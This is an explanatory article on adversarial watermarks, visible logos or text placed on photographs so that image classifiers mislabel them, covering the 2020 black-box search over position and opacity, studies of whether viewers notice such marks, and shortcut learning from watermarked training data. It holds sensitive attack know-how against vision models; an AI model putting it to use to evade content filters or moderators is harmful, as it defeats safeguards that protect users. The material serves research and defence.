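# Adversarial watermarks: fooling image classifiers with visible logos and text, and searching for them with few queries

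## What is an adversarial watermark?

An adversarial watermark is a visible logo or line of text laid over a picture, with a position and strength that make an image classifier mislabel the picture. A person can still see what the picture shows. The mark itself can be ordinary. The best-known version, *Adv-watermark* (Jia et al., 2020), used the logos of five universities, the logos of a computing conference, and lines of text in five colours. A university logo covering a sixteenth of the picture caused a wrong label for 69% of the test images, averaged over five classifiers. The picture under the mark is called the host image, and using a visible watermark to cause a wrong label is called a watermark attack.

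### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of Jia and Cao's tests, has 1,000 classes in its standard form. The network outputs one number per class for each picture, and a final step, the softmax function, scales these numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual practice of treating the results as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability.

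Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat scores of 0.50 for "tabby", 0.40 for "tiger cat" and small remainders for everything else. An attacker who wants a wrong label only needs the "tabby" score to fall below another class's score, which can happen while it is still far from zero.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake while a person still sees the original content. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early instances to 1988. In 2004 researchers showed that such inputs existed for the simple classifiers used in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups found an effective way to make them for neural networks. NIST calls this an evasion attack, meaning that the attacker changes only the input to the finished system and leaves the training data and model alone.

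Most of this work uses noise, meaning small changes scattered over the pixels, and noise attacks need a rule for how much change is allowed. The common rules rest on three measures of the distance between the original picture and the altered one:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, whatever the size of the difference.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares and take the root. Many tiny changes can still give a small total.
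- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. A limit on L∞ gives every pixel the same small allowance, with no limit on how many pixels use it.

Brightness in a digital picture typically runs from 0 to 255 in each colour, and a typical L∞ limit is 8 of those levels. Noise can work with far smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner caused errors in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of at most one level. They also concede that none of the three measures matches human judgement of similarity perfectly. Watermark attacks exploit that mismatch, because a logo breaks any ordinary L∞ limit but people read watermarked pictures every day without trouble. Jia and Cao place their method among the attacks that drop these distance limits and aim for changes that look realistic.

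Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how to change each pixel to make the correct answer least likely. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit pictures and read the outputs, as a customer of an online recognition service might. Each submitted picture is one query. A black-box attack is score-based if the outputs include class probabilities and decision-based if they include only the chosen label. According to NIST, the main difficulty in black-box attacks is keeping the number of queries down, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Jia and Cao's attack is black-box and score-based. It relies on the probability of the correct class, which a service that returns only a label does not provide.

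An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must assign the specific label the attacker chose beforehand. The 2020 paper formulates its problem as an untargeted attack. The attack success rate is the share of tested images on which the attack succeeds.

That rate depends on which images are counted. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, some attacks need no change on the other 20% of images. An untargeted success rate is therefore most informative when the test set contains only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

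### How a visible mark goes onto a picture

Photographers and stock-photo services put visible watermarks on their pictures to show ownership and discourage copying. In *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks*, Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2017) say that a watermark is usually a semi-transparent image of a name or logo, and that stock marketplaces lay them over previews of many millions of photographs. A good watermark must be easy to see but hide little of the picture, and these requirements conflict.

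The standard technique is alpha blending, a weighted average of the mark and the host image at each pixel. The weight, α, is the opacity of the mark. Dekel and colleagues write it as a fraction between 0 and 1, while Jia and Cao use a scale from 0 (invisible) to 255 (solid). They call this number "transparency", although a higher value makes the mark less transparent. For every pixel inside the mark,

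new pixel = (watermark × α + host × (255 − α)) / 255

and outside the mark the host pixel stays as it was. In a colour picture the same sum applies to red, green and blue separately.

A black mark (value 0) laid over a fairly bright host pixel (value 200) darkens the pixel to 200 × 155 / 255, or about 122, at α = 100, and to 200 × 55 / 255, or about 43, at α = 200. These are drops of 78 and 157 levels, while noise attacks often allow a change of 8.

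Rearranging the formula shows what governs the size of the change:

change = α × (watermark − host) / 255

So contrast matters as much as opacity. A white mark, value 255, would raise the same host pixel by only 22 levels at α = 100, and a mark of exactly the host's colour would change nothing at any opacity. No pixel can change by more than α levels. The host image also shows through the mark. Under an evenly coloured part of the mark, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring host pixels shrinks to 61% of its original size at α = 100 and to 22% at α = 200.

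The change is large but local. Jia and Cao set the size of a mark by a scale factor, which is a fraction of the host image's width and height. They resize the mark, keeping its proportions, until it just fits within that fraction. At a scale of one quarter, a square logo on a host image of 224 × 224 pixels (a common input size for classifiers) covers 56 × 56 pixels, or 6.25% of the picture. Wide marks cover less at the same scale. One of the conference logos is three times as wide as it is high, so it covers only about a forty-eighth of the picture, a third of the area of the square logo.

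A coverage of 6.25% is within the range that other researchers use for watermarks. Robinette and Johnson (2025), in *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation*, built two sets of test pictures for a tool that erases visible marks. Solid marks cover 6% of the image in one set and 35% in the other. Jia and Cao's largest square logos cover more than either, about 44% of the picture, because their sides are two thirds as long as the picture's.

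Whether a logo changes a picture more than noise does depends on the measure. Noise that shifts every pixel of a 224 × 224 picture by 8 levels adds up to about 401,000 levels of change in each colour channel. A solid black square of 56 × 56 pixels at α = 100, over an area of brightness 200, adds up to less, about 246,000. L2 gives more weight to large changes in single pixels and reverses the order, with about 17 for the square and 7 for the noise when brightness is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On L∞, the square is at nearly ten times the limit. A real logo has gaps and lighter parts, so it would usually score lower than a black square on the first two measures, but it would still exceed the L∞ limit almost anywhere it was visible.

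### Three numbers

In a noise attack on a colour picture of this size, the attacker can adjust 150,528 separate values, one for each colour channel of each pixel. In a watermark attack, the logo or text and its size are fixed, and the attacker chooses only the mark's opacity α and the pixel position (p, q) of its corner in the host image.

Jia and Cao state the task as an optimisation problem:

minimise f_t(g(H, W, p, q, α)), subject to α ≤ L

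Here H is the host image and W the watermark. The function g blends the two by the formula above and returns the marked picture, f_t is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class t, and L is the maximum opacity. The goal is to find the position and opacity at which the mark most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct class. In the experiments, α ranges from 100 to 200. The upper limit keeps the mark from turning solid, and the lower limit rules out a mark so faint that it would amount to ordinary noise.

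The attacker only has to choose the logo's horizontal position, vertical position and opacity. A 56-pixel logo can sit in 169 × 169 positions on a 224-pixel picture, and with 101 whole-number opacities that makes about 2.9 million combinations. An attacker with unlimited queries could try them all, but sending that many for each picture to a real service is impractical. The 2020 paper therefore pairs the watermark with basin hopping evolution, a search method that samples a small part of these combinations.

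The restriction limits the attacker, who can shape noise to suit the model under attack but can't change the design of a university logo. If none of the 2.9 million settings produces a wrong label for a picture, that logo can't fool the model on that picture at that size. Jia and Cao also left out rotation, which would have added a fourth number. On the other hand, the attack adds nothing to the picture except a normal mark blended in the normal way. When Jia and Cao compared adversarial watermarks with harmless ones on the same pictures, the only difference was position. The same mark may change the label in one spot but not a few dozen pixels away.

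The person who places the mark may not intend to harm anyone. Jia and Cao suggest that people who post photographs online could use such a mark both to claim ownership and to make unwanted recognition programs misread the picture.

### Other work with similar names

"Adversarial" and "watermark" appear together in several lines of research that have little to do with this one.

Some researchers add noise to a picture to protect its visible watermark from removal tools. *Watermark Vaccine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds imperceptible noise of at most 8 levels to the host image before the logo goes on, so that a removal network either ruins the picture or leaves the logo in place. *Adversarial watermark* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also attacks the removal network.

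Other marks are hidden in the picture and meant for software to read. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes one that Google places in all its AI-generated images to record where they came from. *CMUA-Watermark* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase "adversarial watermark" differently, for an invisible pattern on photographs of faces that makes deepfake programs produce distorted results.

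Some attacks erase such provenance marks. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites the winning entry in a 2024 removal contest, which used a generative model to regenerate each picture, removing various hidden signals while keeping image quality high. Jia and Cao's work differs in using the watermark to carry out the attack.

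## Would a person notice that a watermark is an attack?

People who put a logo on a photograph want others to see it. Jia and Cao claim only that an adversarial watermark "will not arouse people's suspicion", and they argue from two premises:

1. People often meet watermarked pictures.
2. A watermark leaves the content of the picture readable.

A viewer therefore sees the mark, takes it for an ordinary claim of ownership and looks no further.

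Jia and Cao's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a mark placed to lower a classifier's score looks like one a photographer would place. Someone who sees watermarks every day may still find it odd to see one across a dog's face. The 2020 paper reports no study with human viewers, so only the argument supports the claim about suspicion.

### Unseen and unsuspected

An attack can escape human attention in two ways: people can't see the alteration, or they see it and think nothing of it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separate these cases in a classification of what attackers may do to an input. Three of their categories matter for watermarks:

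- An indistinguishable perturbation starts from a picture the attacker did not choose, and no person can detect the change.
- A content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given picture. The change can be obvious as long as the content survives, so a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- A non-suspicious input can be anything at all, provided that it looks to a person like a real input.

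People can distinguish a visibly watermarked picture from the original, but the change is content-preserving if they can still tell what the picture shows. Jia and Cao claim that the result is also non-suspicious. Visibility in itself is not much of a weakness. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example.

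Hidden patches and visible watermarks need different tests. *IAP* (2025) presents a patch (an alteration confined to one region of the picture) that people are not supposed to see. The researchers showed 28 people with a background in machine learning pairs of altered and clean pictures, side by side. The participants picked out the altered picture 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch attack. Almost everyone would spot a watermark in the same test, but that would not show whether they suspected an attack. People who see a watermarked photograph normally have no clean copy to compare it with, and even if they notice the mark, it has an innocent explanation.

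Whether suspicion matters depends on who is looking. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and alters the video to get past a copyright filter. The audience is on the pirate's side and tolerates obvious cropping. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person faces viewers who are neither allies nor opponents. At an entrance with both face recognition and security guards, the attacker has to avoid looking odd. People who mark their own photographs to fool unwanted recognition programs are in a situation closest to the pirate's, since friends who notice a strangely placed logo have no reason to act on it. Suspicion matters when, for example, a banned picture has to get past both an automatic filter and a human moderator.

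That moderator can't treat every mark as a warning sign. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), a study of misleading words written onto pictures, cites a finding that half of the images in LAION2B, a widely used image collection, contain text. Blocking all text would therefore block a great deal of legitimate material. The researchers expect a gatekeeper to become suspicious when the same words appear on one picture after another.

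People expect a photographer's logo to recur, which helps a watermark avoid suspicion. Its position is more likely to reveal the attack. Jia and Cao's search chooses a new position and opacity for each picture, so a moderator who looked through a batch from one account could see the same logo in different places and at different opacities. A photographer would more likely keep the logo in one place throughout a batch.

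### Does the content stay readable?

Jia and Cao set loose limits on the mark. It can be 39% to 78% opaque, and their best success rates, about 97%, came from the largest university logos, which cover nearly half the picture.

The search also limits only the mark's opacity, so nothing in it keeps the subject visible. Jia and Cao say the attack works because the mark disturbs the local regions that determine the label. In a photograph of a dog, those regions will often be on the dog, where a person would also look. The premise about readability is therefore safest for small marks, but attacks with small marks fail more often.

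Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, adapted the watermark attack to video and compared it with their own logo attack. They object that its watermarks can interfere with the main content and differ markedly from the harmless ones people see every day. They support this with example frames, but the criticism comes from researchers with a competing attack. Their measurements suggest that the problem is where the watermarks are placed rather than how large they are. In untargeted tests on two of their four video collections, the watermarks covered about 4% to 5% of the frame, while the logos covered 5% to 6%.

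### Marks kept to plausible places

Jia and Cao ran one quantitative experiment that restricted where the watermark could go. It used face photographs from the CASIA-WebFace dataset and an InceptionV1 classifier they had trained on that dataset. A face detector drew a rectangle around each face, and the search could place the watermark only in the strips to the left and right of the rectangle.

The attack succeeded on 62% of the pictures when the MIT logo was a quarter of the picture's width and height, and on 54% when it was one eighth, which reduces the logo's area to a quarter of what it was. With the logo of the 2020 conference, the same reduction in size lowered the success rate from 63% to 53%. With red text, the rate fell from 61% at font size 22 to 50% at size 18.

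This is the best evidence in the 2020 paper that a mark can work while the subject stays in full view. Jia and Cao give no rate for free placement on the same classifier and photographs, so it is hard to tell how much the restriction lowers the success rate. They also chose their test pictures at random without saying whether they removed those the classifier already got wrong, and keeping them would inflate these rates. A logo beside the face could also be somewhere people don't expect one, such as at ear height, halfway up the picture.

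To make the result look more realistic, Jia and Cao used the logos of several TV stations and confined them to the upper right corner of the picture. They show examples in which the label changed, so the attack sometimes works from a corner, but they give no success rate.

Work on video offers some evidence about what corner placement costs. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LogoStyleFool*, built the preference for small logos near corners into the score that guides their search. For an untargeted attack, the search tries to maximise

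R = log(1 − p) − μ_a × (area of the logo) − μ_d × (distance to the nearest corner)

Here p is the classifier's probability for the correct class, and the weights μ_a and μ_d set how heavily a logo is penalized for size and distance. When μ_d is zero, the search can put the logo anywhere without penalty.

Cao and colleagues tried this on frames of 112 × 112 pixels. In untargeted attacks, the logos' average distance from the nearest corner rose from about 12 pixels to 35. A square logo of average size in the exact centre would be about 60 pixels away, so the logos had moved more than halfway to the centre. The success rate improved a little and the number of queries fell considerably, but the logos now hid part of the action. Removing the penalty on size had a similar effect, with the average logo growing from 733 pixels to 894.

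Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a later version of this attack and found no gain from leaving the corners. Their untargeted attack succeeded on 96% of videos with the distance penalty and 90% without it. Before the final stage, in which the attack also alters individual pixels inside the logo, the rate was 80% with or without the penalty. They tested 100 videos, so the six-point gap is only weak evidence that the penalty helps, but the results give no sign that it does much harm.

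A plain watermark might work less well in a corner. The video attacks can choose among 80 logos, vary the size and repaint the logo in different styles. Jia and Cao's method uses a fixed logo at a fixed size, and restricting it to a corner would also remove most of its choice of position.

### What viewers noticed

Tang and colleagues also tested corner placement on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant watched 20 videos with a logo in a corner, 20 with one in the centre and 20 with none. Participants rated how hard it was to notice "an anomalous element", from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), and how much it disturbed their understanding, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (severely).

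| Logo position | Hard to notice | Disturbs understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Centre | 2.7 | 3.8 |

These ratings count against any attack that is free to put its mark wherever the classifier is weakest. They don't show whether the corner logos were unsuspicious, because the question told viewers to look for something anomalous. Tang and colleagues also give no ratings for the 20 clean videos, which would show how people answer when there is nothing to find.

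The same team ran a separate test with a clean comparison. Fifty people rated the naturalness of 15 altered and 15 unaltered videos on a five-point scale, without knowing which were which. The unaltered videos scored slightly higher. Another 50 people, who knew which videos had an added logo, judged whether the logo affected the content. They gave more than half of the altered videos the best possible rating.

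This is the human evidence that best supports the idea behind adversarial watermarks, but it concerns small, restyled logos that the search had pushed towards the corners of videos. Television has made corner logos familiar, so someone who accepts one on a video clip might react differently to a university crest in the middle of a photograph.

### More natural than what?

Other studies of natural-looking attacks often lack a comparison with unaltered pictures, even though that comparison can change the conclusion. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) describes an attack that gives its alterations a natural style. In its study, 130 people viewed pictures one at a time and judged whether each was "natural and realistic". They judged camouflaged pictures to be so 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for pictures with faint noise and 19.0% for pictures with a conspicuous patch. Every picture in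 the test was adversarial, so the study did not measure how often the same people would have accepted an unaltered one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested that attack and four others in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*. They applied each attack to cars in a driving simulator and had 126 people rate the pictures for naturalness from 1 to 5. Unaltered cars scored 3.93 on average. The most natural of the attacks scored 2.77, and the camouflage attack scored no higher. The earlier study used different pictures and a different rating scale, so the scores can't be compared directly. Still, the camouflage attack, which looked good next to a crude patch in the earlier study, looked much less natural than an unaltered car in this one.

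Other papers in the field also make untested claims like the one in the 2020 watermark paper. Li and colleagues surveyed 48 papers on attacks in the physical world and found 20 that stressed how natural or stealthy their attack was. Eleven of the 20 contained no experiment to support this, and five used human participants.

*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outline of a familiar logo and recolours its interior to mislead models that link images with text. People and a language model, GPT-6.1Sol, rated how natural the logos looked. Both gave them higher average ratings than the other adversarial patches in the comparison, in ordinary and infrared pictures.

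That ranking doesn't show that the logos are unsuspicious. Viewers could rank a recoloured logo above a glaring random patch and still find the logo strange enough to suspect. People who know a brand may spot the wrong colours at once, a problem that an unmodified watermark avoids. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their logos looked more plausible than other attacks on the samples they tested. The language model's agreement adds little, because it also compared the logos with other attacks.

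Naturalness is also only an indirect measure of suspicion, which researchers can measure directly. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked people whether a computer had altered the texts they read, some of which were originals and some of which had words changed to fool a language classifier. The participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Since people suspect some unaltered texts anyway, an attack only has to keep suspicion near the rate for originals.

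The equivalent comparison for watermarks would be between adversarial and innocent marks. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison possible for cars by including some with harmless painted designs alongside the plain ones. A watermark study could put the same logo on every photograph, at the same size and opacity. Photographers would choose its position on half of the photographs, the attack algorithm would set it on the rest, and viewers would say which pictures they thought someone had tampered with. The study would also need varied photographs, since Li and colleagues found that changes in light, distance and viewing angle alone could raise an attack's naturalness rating by up to 35%.

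## Why does a watermark change a classifier's answer?

A watermark hides part of the host image and adds a new shape to it. Either change could cause a wrong label, and there are three explanations of how.

Occlusion means that the mark covers the parts of the object that support the right label. If occlusion alone explains the change, it doesn't matter what the logo shows, so a plain grey square of the same size and opacity should work about as well in the same place. The mark should work only where it covers part of the object, and the wrong label should usually be a class that already scored nearly as high as the right one, such as "tiger cat" for a tabby.

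A watermark provides competing evidence when it resembles something the network has learned to recognise. Lettering, for example, might raise the score for "book jacket". If this explains the changed answer, a blank square should be much less effective than the logo, the logo should have some effect even on empty background, and the same logo should push many different pictures towards the same few labels.

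A shortcut is a special case of competing evidence, in which the mark and the class happen to be linked in the training data. If many training photographs of cardboard boxes carried watermarks, the network may have learned to treat a watermark as a sign of a box. The wrong labels should then mostly be classes whose training photographs carried similar marks, and the effect should disappear in a network trained on unmarked photographs.

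A classifier's probabilities alone don't separate these explanations well, because they always add up to 1. The softmax function gives the correct class t the probability

p_t = e^(z_t) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

where z_k is the network's raw score for class k and K is the number of classes. Hiding evidence for the right class shrinks the top of this fraction, and adding evidence for another class enlarges the bottom. Suppose a photograph has probabilities of 0.50 for "tabby", 0.40 for "tiger cat" and 0.01 for "carton". If a mark lowers the raw score for "tabby" by 0.5, its probability falls to 0.38 and the label becomes "tiger cat". If the mark instead raises the raw score for "carton" by 5, "tabby" falls further, to 0.20, although its own raw score hasn't changed at all. The search by Jia and colleagues minimises p_t, so it can exploit either effect.

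### Heat maps and layers

Jia and colleagues argue that the mark disturbs the regions that decide the label, and they support this with heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM. A late layer of an image classifier holds a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM estimates how strongly each grid affects the raw score of one chosen class, uses these estimates as weights to add the grids together, and keeps only the positive values. The result, laid over the picture, shows which regions supported that class.

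The 2020 paper shows such maps for a few pictures that the classifier ResNet101 labelled correctly, and for the same pictures with an adversarial watermark. The hottest points moved when the watermark was added, but all three explanations predict that. If a logo covers a dog's face, any remaining support for the dog must come from elsewhere in the picture. If the logo resembles another object, the hot spot can move onto the logo.

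Jia and colleagues also don't say which class the second set of maps represents. Grad-CAM draws a different map for each class, so a map for the new label could differ from a map for the old one even without a watermark. Resolution is another problem, because ResNet101's last convolutional layer normally reduces a 224-pixel picture to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, which makes a 56-pixel logo less than two cells wide. Two maps for each marked picture, one for the old label and one for the new, would be more informative. Heat on the logo in the map for the new label would be evidence against pure occlusion.

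Their other analysis follows the disturbance through the layers of VGG16, another ImageNet classifier. For each layer l they calculated

E_l = ||f_l(x_w) − f_l(x)|| / ||f_l(x)||

where x is the clean picture, x_w is the same picture with a watermark, and f_l(x) is the list of values that layer l produces. The double bars mean the L2 length of a list. E_l is therefore the size of the change relative to the original values, and 0.6 means a change 60% as long as the original list.

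Jia and colleagues averaged E_l, the disturbance at layer l, over 30 pictures with adversarial watermarks and over the same 30 pictures with the marks in ordinary positions. The disturbance grew from layer to layer. They attribute the different outcomes for the two sets to the top layer, whose features determine the label.

E_l measures how much the values change, but not in which direction. Take a layer with only two values, 3 and 4, whose L2 length is 5. E_l is 3/5, or 0.6, whether the mark lowers the 4 to 1 or raises it to 7. A mark that removes evidence and one that adds evidence can therefore give identical curves. The comparison is also partly circular, because the search chose the adversarial positions for their effect on the output, so a larger disturbance near the output is expected.

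The comparison also shows that the logo's presence wasn't enough by itself, since the same marks fooled the network in one position and not in another. This fits occlusion best, but it doesn't rule out competing evidence. A logo may be easier to recognise against a smooth background than against fur, and its evidence may be decisive only where it also covers part of the object.

The success rates in the 2020 paper give some further support to occlusion as an explanation. University logos covering about 6% of the picture fooled the five classifiers on 69% of pictures on average, and conference logos covering about 4% did so on 68%. At about 11% and 10% coverage, the rates were 79% and 80%. (These coverages are calculated from the scale and shape of the logos, assuming the university logos are roughly square.) Logos of similar area did about equally well despite their different designs. But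 comparing areas doesn't isolate the effect of occlusion, because a larger logo hides more of the picture and can also be easier for the network to recognise.

### Watermarks in the training pictures

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a shortcut as a model's use of a correlation irrelevant to the intended task. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as the one between ducks and water. Others come from how people collected the data. In the survey's example, every waterbird photograph has a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does, so a network can classify the training images perfectly by detecting the signature.

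Training does nothing to discourage this. The network gets pictures and labels but isn't told what makes a bird a waterbird, and a right answer counts the same whatever evidence it used. The survey gives several reasons why networks often learn the shortcut even when the proper evidence is also present. The shortcut may be easier to learn or less noisy than the bird's own features. Very large networks can also memorise the few training pictures that don't fit the shortcut.

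Many of ImageNet's training photographs for the class "carton" carry watermarks in Chinese characters, usually in the centre. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes an earlier finding that the standard PyTorch version of VGG16 uses these characters to predict "carton". Jia and colleagues measured the disturbance layer by layer in the same architecture.

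The problem extends beyond cardboard boxes. *DORA* (2022) examined ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet101, and found a cluster of seven units near its output that responded to Chinese watermarks. The network frequently gave high scores to "carton", "apron", "swab", "monitor" and "broom" when it classified artificial pictures generated to excite these units as strongly as possible. The ImageNet photographs that most excited the same units also contained Chinese watermarks.

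Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, ran a broader test on 20 networks trained on ImageNet. These included the architectures of four of the five classifiers in the 2020 watermark paper. The researchers used 998 ImageNet pictures, after removing two that already had Chinese watermarks. They made four copies of each picture and added a random string of seven characters to each, using Chinese characters in one copy, Latin letters in another, Hindi characters in the third and digits in the fourth. Each string was in font size 30 on a 224 × 224 pixel picture, at a random position where all of it was visible.

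For each class in each network, they then asked how well the class's raw score separated marked pictures from clean ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen marked picture gets a higher score for the class than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the score carries no information about the mark. An AUC of 1 means that the mark always raises the class above the clean pictures, and 0 means that it always pushes the class below them. Since both extremes reveal a reaction to the mark, the researchers used

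d = max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

as their measure of sensitivity.

Chinese text stood out from the other three scripts. The classes that best detected it included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no obvious connection with writing. The classes that best detected the other scripts, such as "web site" and "book jacket", do have an obvious connection. Nearly all the networks had classes that were sensitive to Chinese marks, and GoogLeNet had 285 such classes out of 1,000.

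Latin letters are ordinary competing evidence for "book jacket", since book jackets have letters on them, but the response of "broom" to Chinese characters is hard to explain except as a shortcut. Chinese text also suppressed some classes, which had AUCs close to 0. A mark can therefore lower the correct class's raw score without covering anything important, so a fall in that score does not prove occlusion.

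The study by Bykov and colleagues only partly controls for occlusion. Chinese characters are usually wider than Latin letters at the same font size and have more strokes, so seven of them hide more of the picture than seven Latin letters would. The study didn't include a blank bar of the same size. However, occlusion alone would not obviously raise the score for "apron", and the watermarks in the training photographs are a separate reason to expect that increase.

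The figure of 285 also doesn't measure how many pictures got a wrong label. A class can respond reliably to a mark even if its probability only rises from 0.001 to 0.002, which leaves the label unchanged.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Zhiheng Li and others, introduced ImageNet-W, a version of the ImageNet validation set with a transparent Chinese watermark over each picture. According to Bykov and colleagues, models' accuracy fell by 10.6% on average. They suggest that the sensitive classes may be the cause, although the mark also hides a little of each picture. Nobody tuned this watermark to individual pictures, so the loss indicates what a mark can do without a search. The loss is far below the success rates of 60% and more in the 2020 tests, although the marks and the sets of networks differ.

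These findings apply less directly to a university logo such as MIT's, because they show only that classifiers learned to use Chinese text as a shortcut. There is no comparable evidence that ImageNet's photographs of any class carried marks resembling that logo. Running the 2020 search with Chinese and Latin text of equal area would show how much the known shortcut adds to an attack.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

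Researchers can't easily tell which ImageNet photographs taught a network to react to a mark, but they can add a watermark to the training data themselves and test its effect. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) did this with ImageNet pictures, and accuracy on clean test pictures fell from 78.9% to 52.4%. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) uses the effect to hinder unwanted training. It blends handwritten digits into each picture that give its class number, so that a network can read the number and learn little about the objects.

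A watermark can influence a classifier even when it appears on only some of the training pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on a growing share of the training pictures. When 25% of them had the mark, it ranked on average between second and third in importance for the answer among 12 parts of the picture, while accuracy changed by only 3.6%. At the extreme, the network called every marked picture a zebra and every unmarked one a horse, so its accuracy was 100% on marked zebras and unmarked horses but only 50% on a test set with no marks.

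 The accuracy figures alone would have missed the early stage of this dependence.

In a test on chest X-rays, the same mark could help or mislead a classifier. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) assigned a symbol to each of five medical labels. About 81% of the training X-rays carried the symbols for the labels that applied, 9% carried the symbols for the labels that didn't, and 10% had no symbols. For each label, one test set had the symbol on every X-ray with the condition, and another had it on every X-ray without the condition. The symbol hides about as much of the image in both sets, so a large gap in accuracy between them suggests that the classifier is using the symbol as a shortcut, rather than failing because the symbol covers part of the X-ray.

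Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measured how a watermark combines with other evidence. He pasted birds onto photographs of land or water and added a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" mark. In training, the background agreed with the type of bird 95% of the time and the watermark 90% of the time. Switching the mark on and off showed that the trained network, a ResNet-50, relied on it. Accuracy was 97.3% when only the watermark disagreed with the bird, 91.9% when only the background disagreed, and 66.5% when both did.

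His simplified mathematical model explains the pattern by adding the weight of each feature that points to the correct label and subtracting the weight of each one that misleads. A feature that agrees with the label with probability u has the weight log(u / (1 − u)), which is about 2.2 for the watermark and 2.9 for the background. If the bird itself agrees with the label 99% of the time, its weight is 4.6. When only the watermark misleads, the total is 4.6 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 5.3, which is positive, so the answer is right. When the background also misleads, the total is 4.6 − 2.9 − 2.2 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong.

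The same sum suggests how occlusion and a shortcut could reinforce each other. With a neutral background, the misleading watermark leaves a margin of 2.4. If the mark also covers half the evidence from the bird, the margin shrinks to 0.1. A logo might therefore need to sit on the object to work, even if the network has learned to associate it with another class. Real networks don't add evidence so simply, but the example shows why an attack's sensitivity to position isn't enough to tell whether it works by occlusion or a shortcut.

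### The same text on three networks

The most recent measurements come from *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026). It compared CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on pictures paired with text, to DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone. The watermarks were transparent English words that named a wrong class. The table shows how much accuracy fell when the word was added.

| Word and picture | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
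|---|---|---|---|
| "husky" on cats | 42% | 16% | 0% |
| "church" on goldfish | 24% | 12% | 0% |

Zaigrajew and colleagues worked with ten classes and picked combinations of word and picture that caused large losses, so these losses are not typical of watermarks in general. Each class had only 50 test pictures, so the 42% for cats is 21 pictures and the 12% for goldfish is six.

The training also made the shortcut stronger. The researchers kept the three large networks fixed and trained a small classifier of one or two layers on the output of each. To make the classifiers more sensitive to watermarks, they added the watermark of the correct class to each training picture, so huskies appeared with the word "husky". The losses therefore reflect both this planted shortcut and whatever CLIP and SigLIP had already learned about written words.

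DINOv2's result suggests that occlusion is not the main cause here, because its classifier performed just as well when the same words covered the same cats. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 never learned to attend to text because its training included no captions. This is only a hypothesis, since the networks also differ in training data and, in CLIP's case, size. The X-ray study found that training on images with text reduced reliance on planted marks. That does not necessarily contradict the hypothesis, because the study's marks were arbitrary symbols, while "husky" is a word that captions use for a dog.

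Another result in the same benchmark is stronger evidence that the text adds a signal for the wrong class, rather than just hiding the object. A network like SigLIP turns each picture into a list of 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space. The researchers compared the points for pictures with and without watermarks, found a direction in which the mark tended to move them, and removed the component along that direction. For SigLIP, the most successful method of finding the direction restored about 96% of the accuracy lost on cats with "husky" and 85% of that lost on goldfish with "church". Removing the component could not have restored the cat if the words had hidden it, so the evidence for the right class had survived and the text had outweighed it. These figures come from only eight cats and six goldfish, and the result may not apply to a logo covering nearly half the picture, which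 hides far more than thin transparent letters do.

### A control with a blank patch

For logos on ordinary classifiers, a fairly simple experiment could measure the share of each explanation. It would compare four versions of each host image, all at the same opacity:

- the logo in the position that the search found
- a blank patch of the same size in that position
- the logo in random positions
- the blank patch in those same random positions

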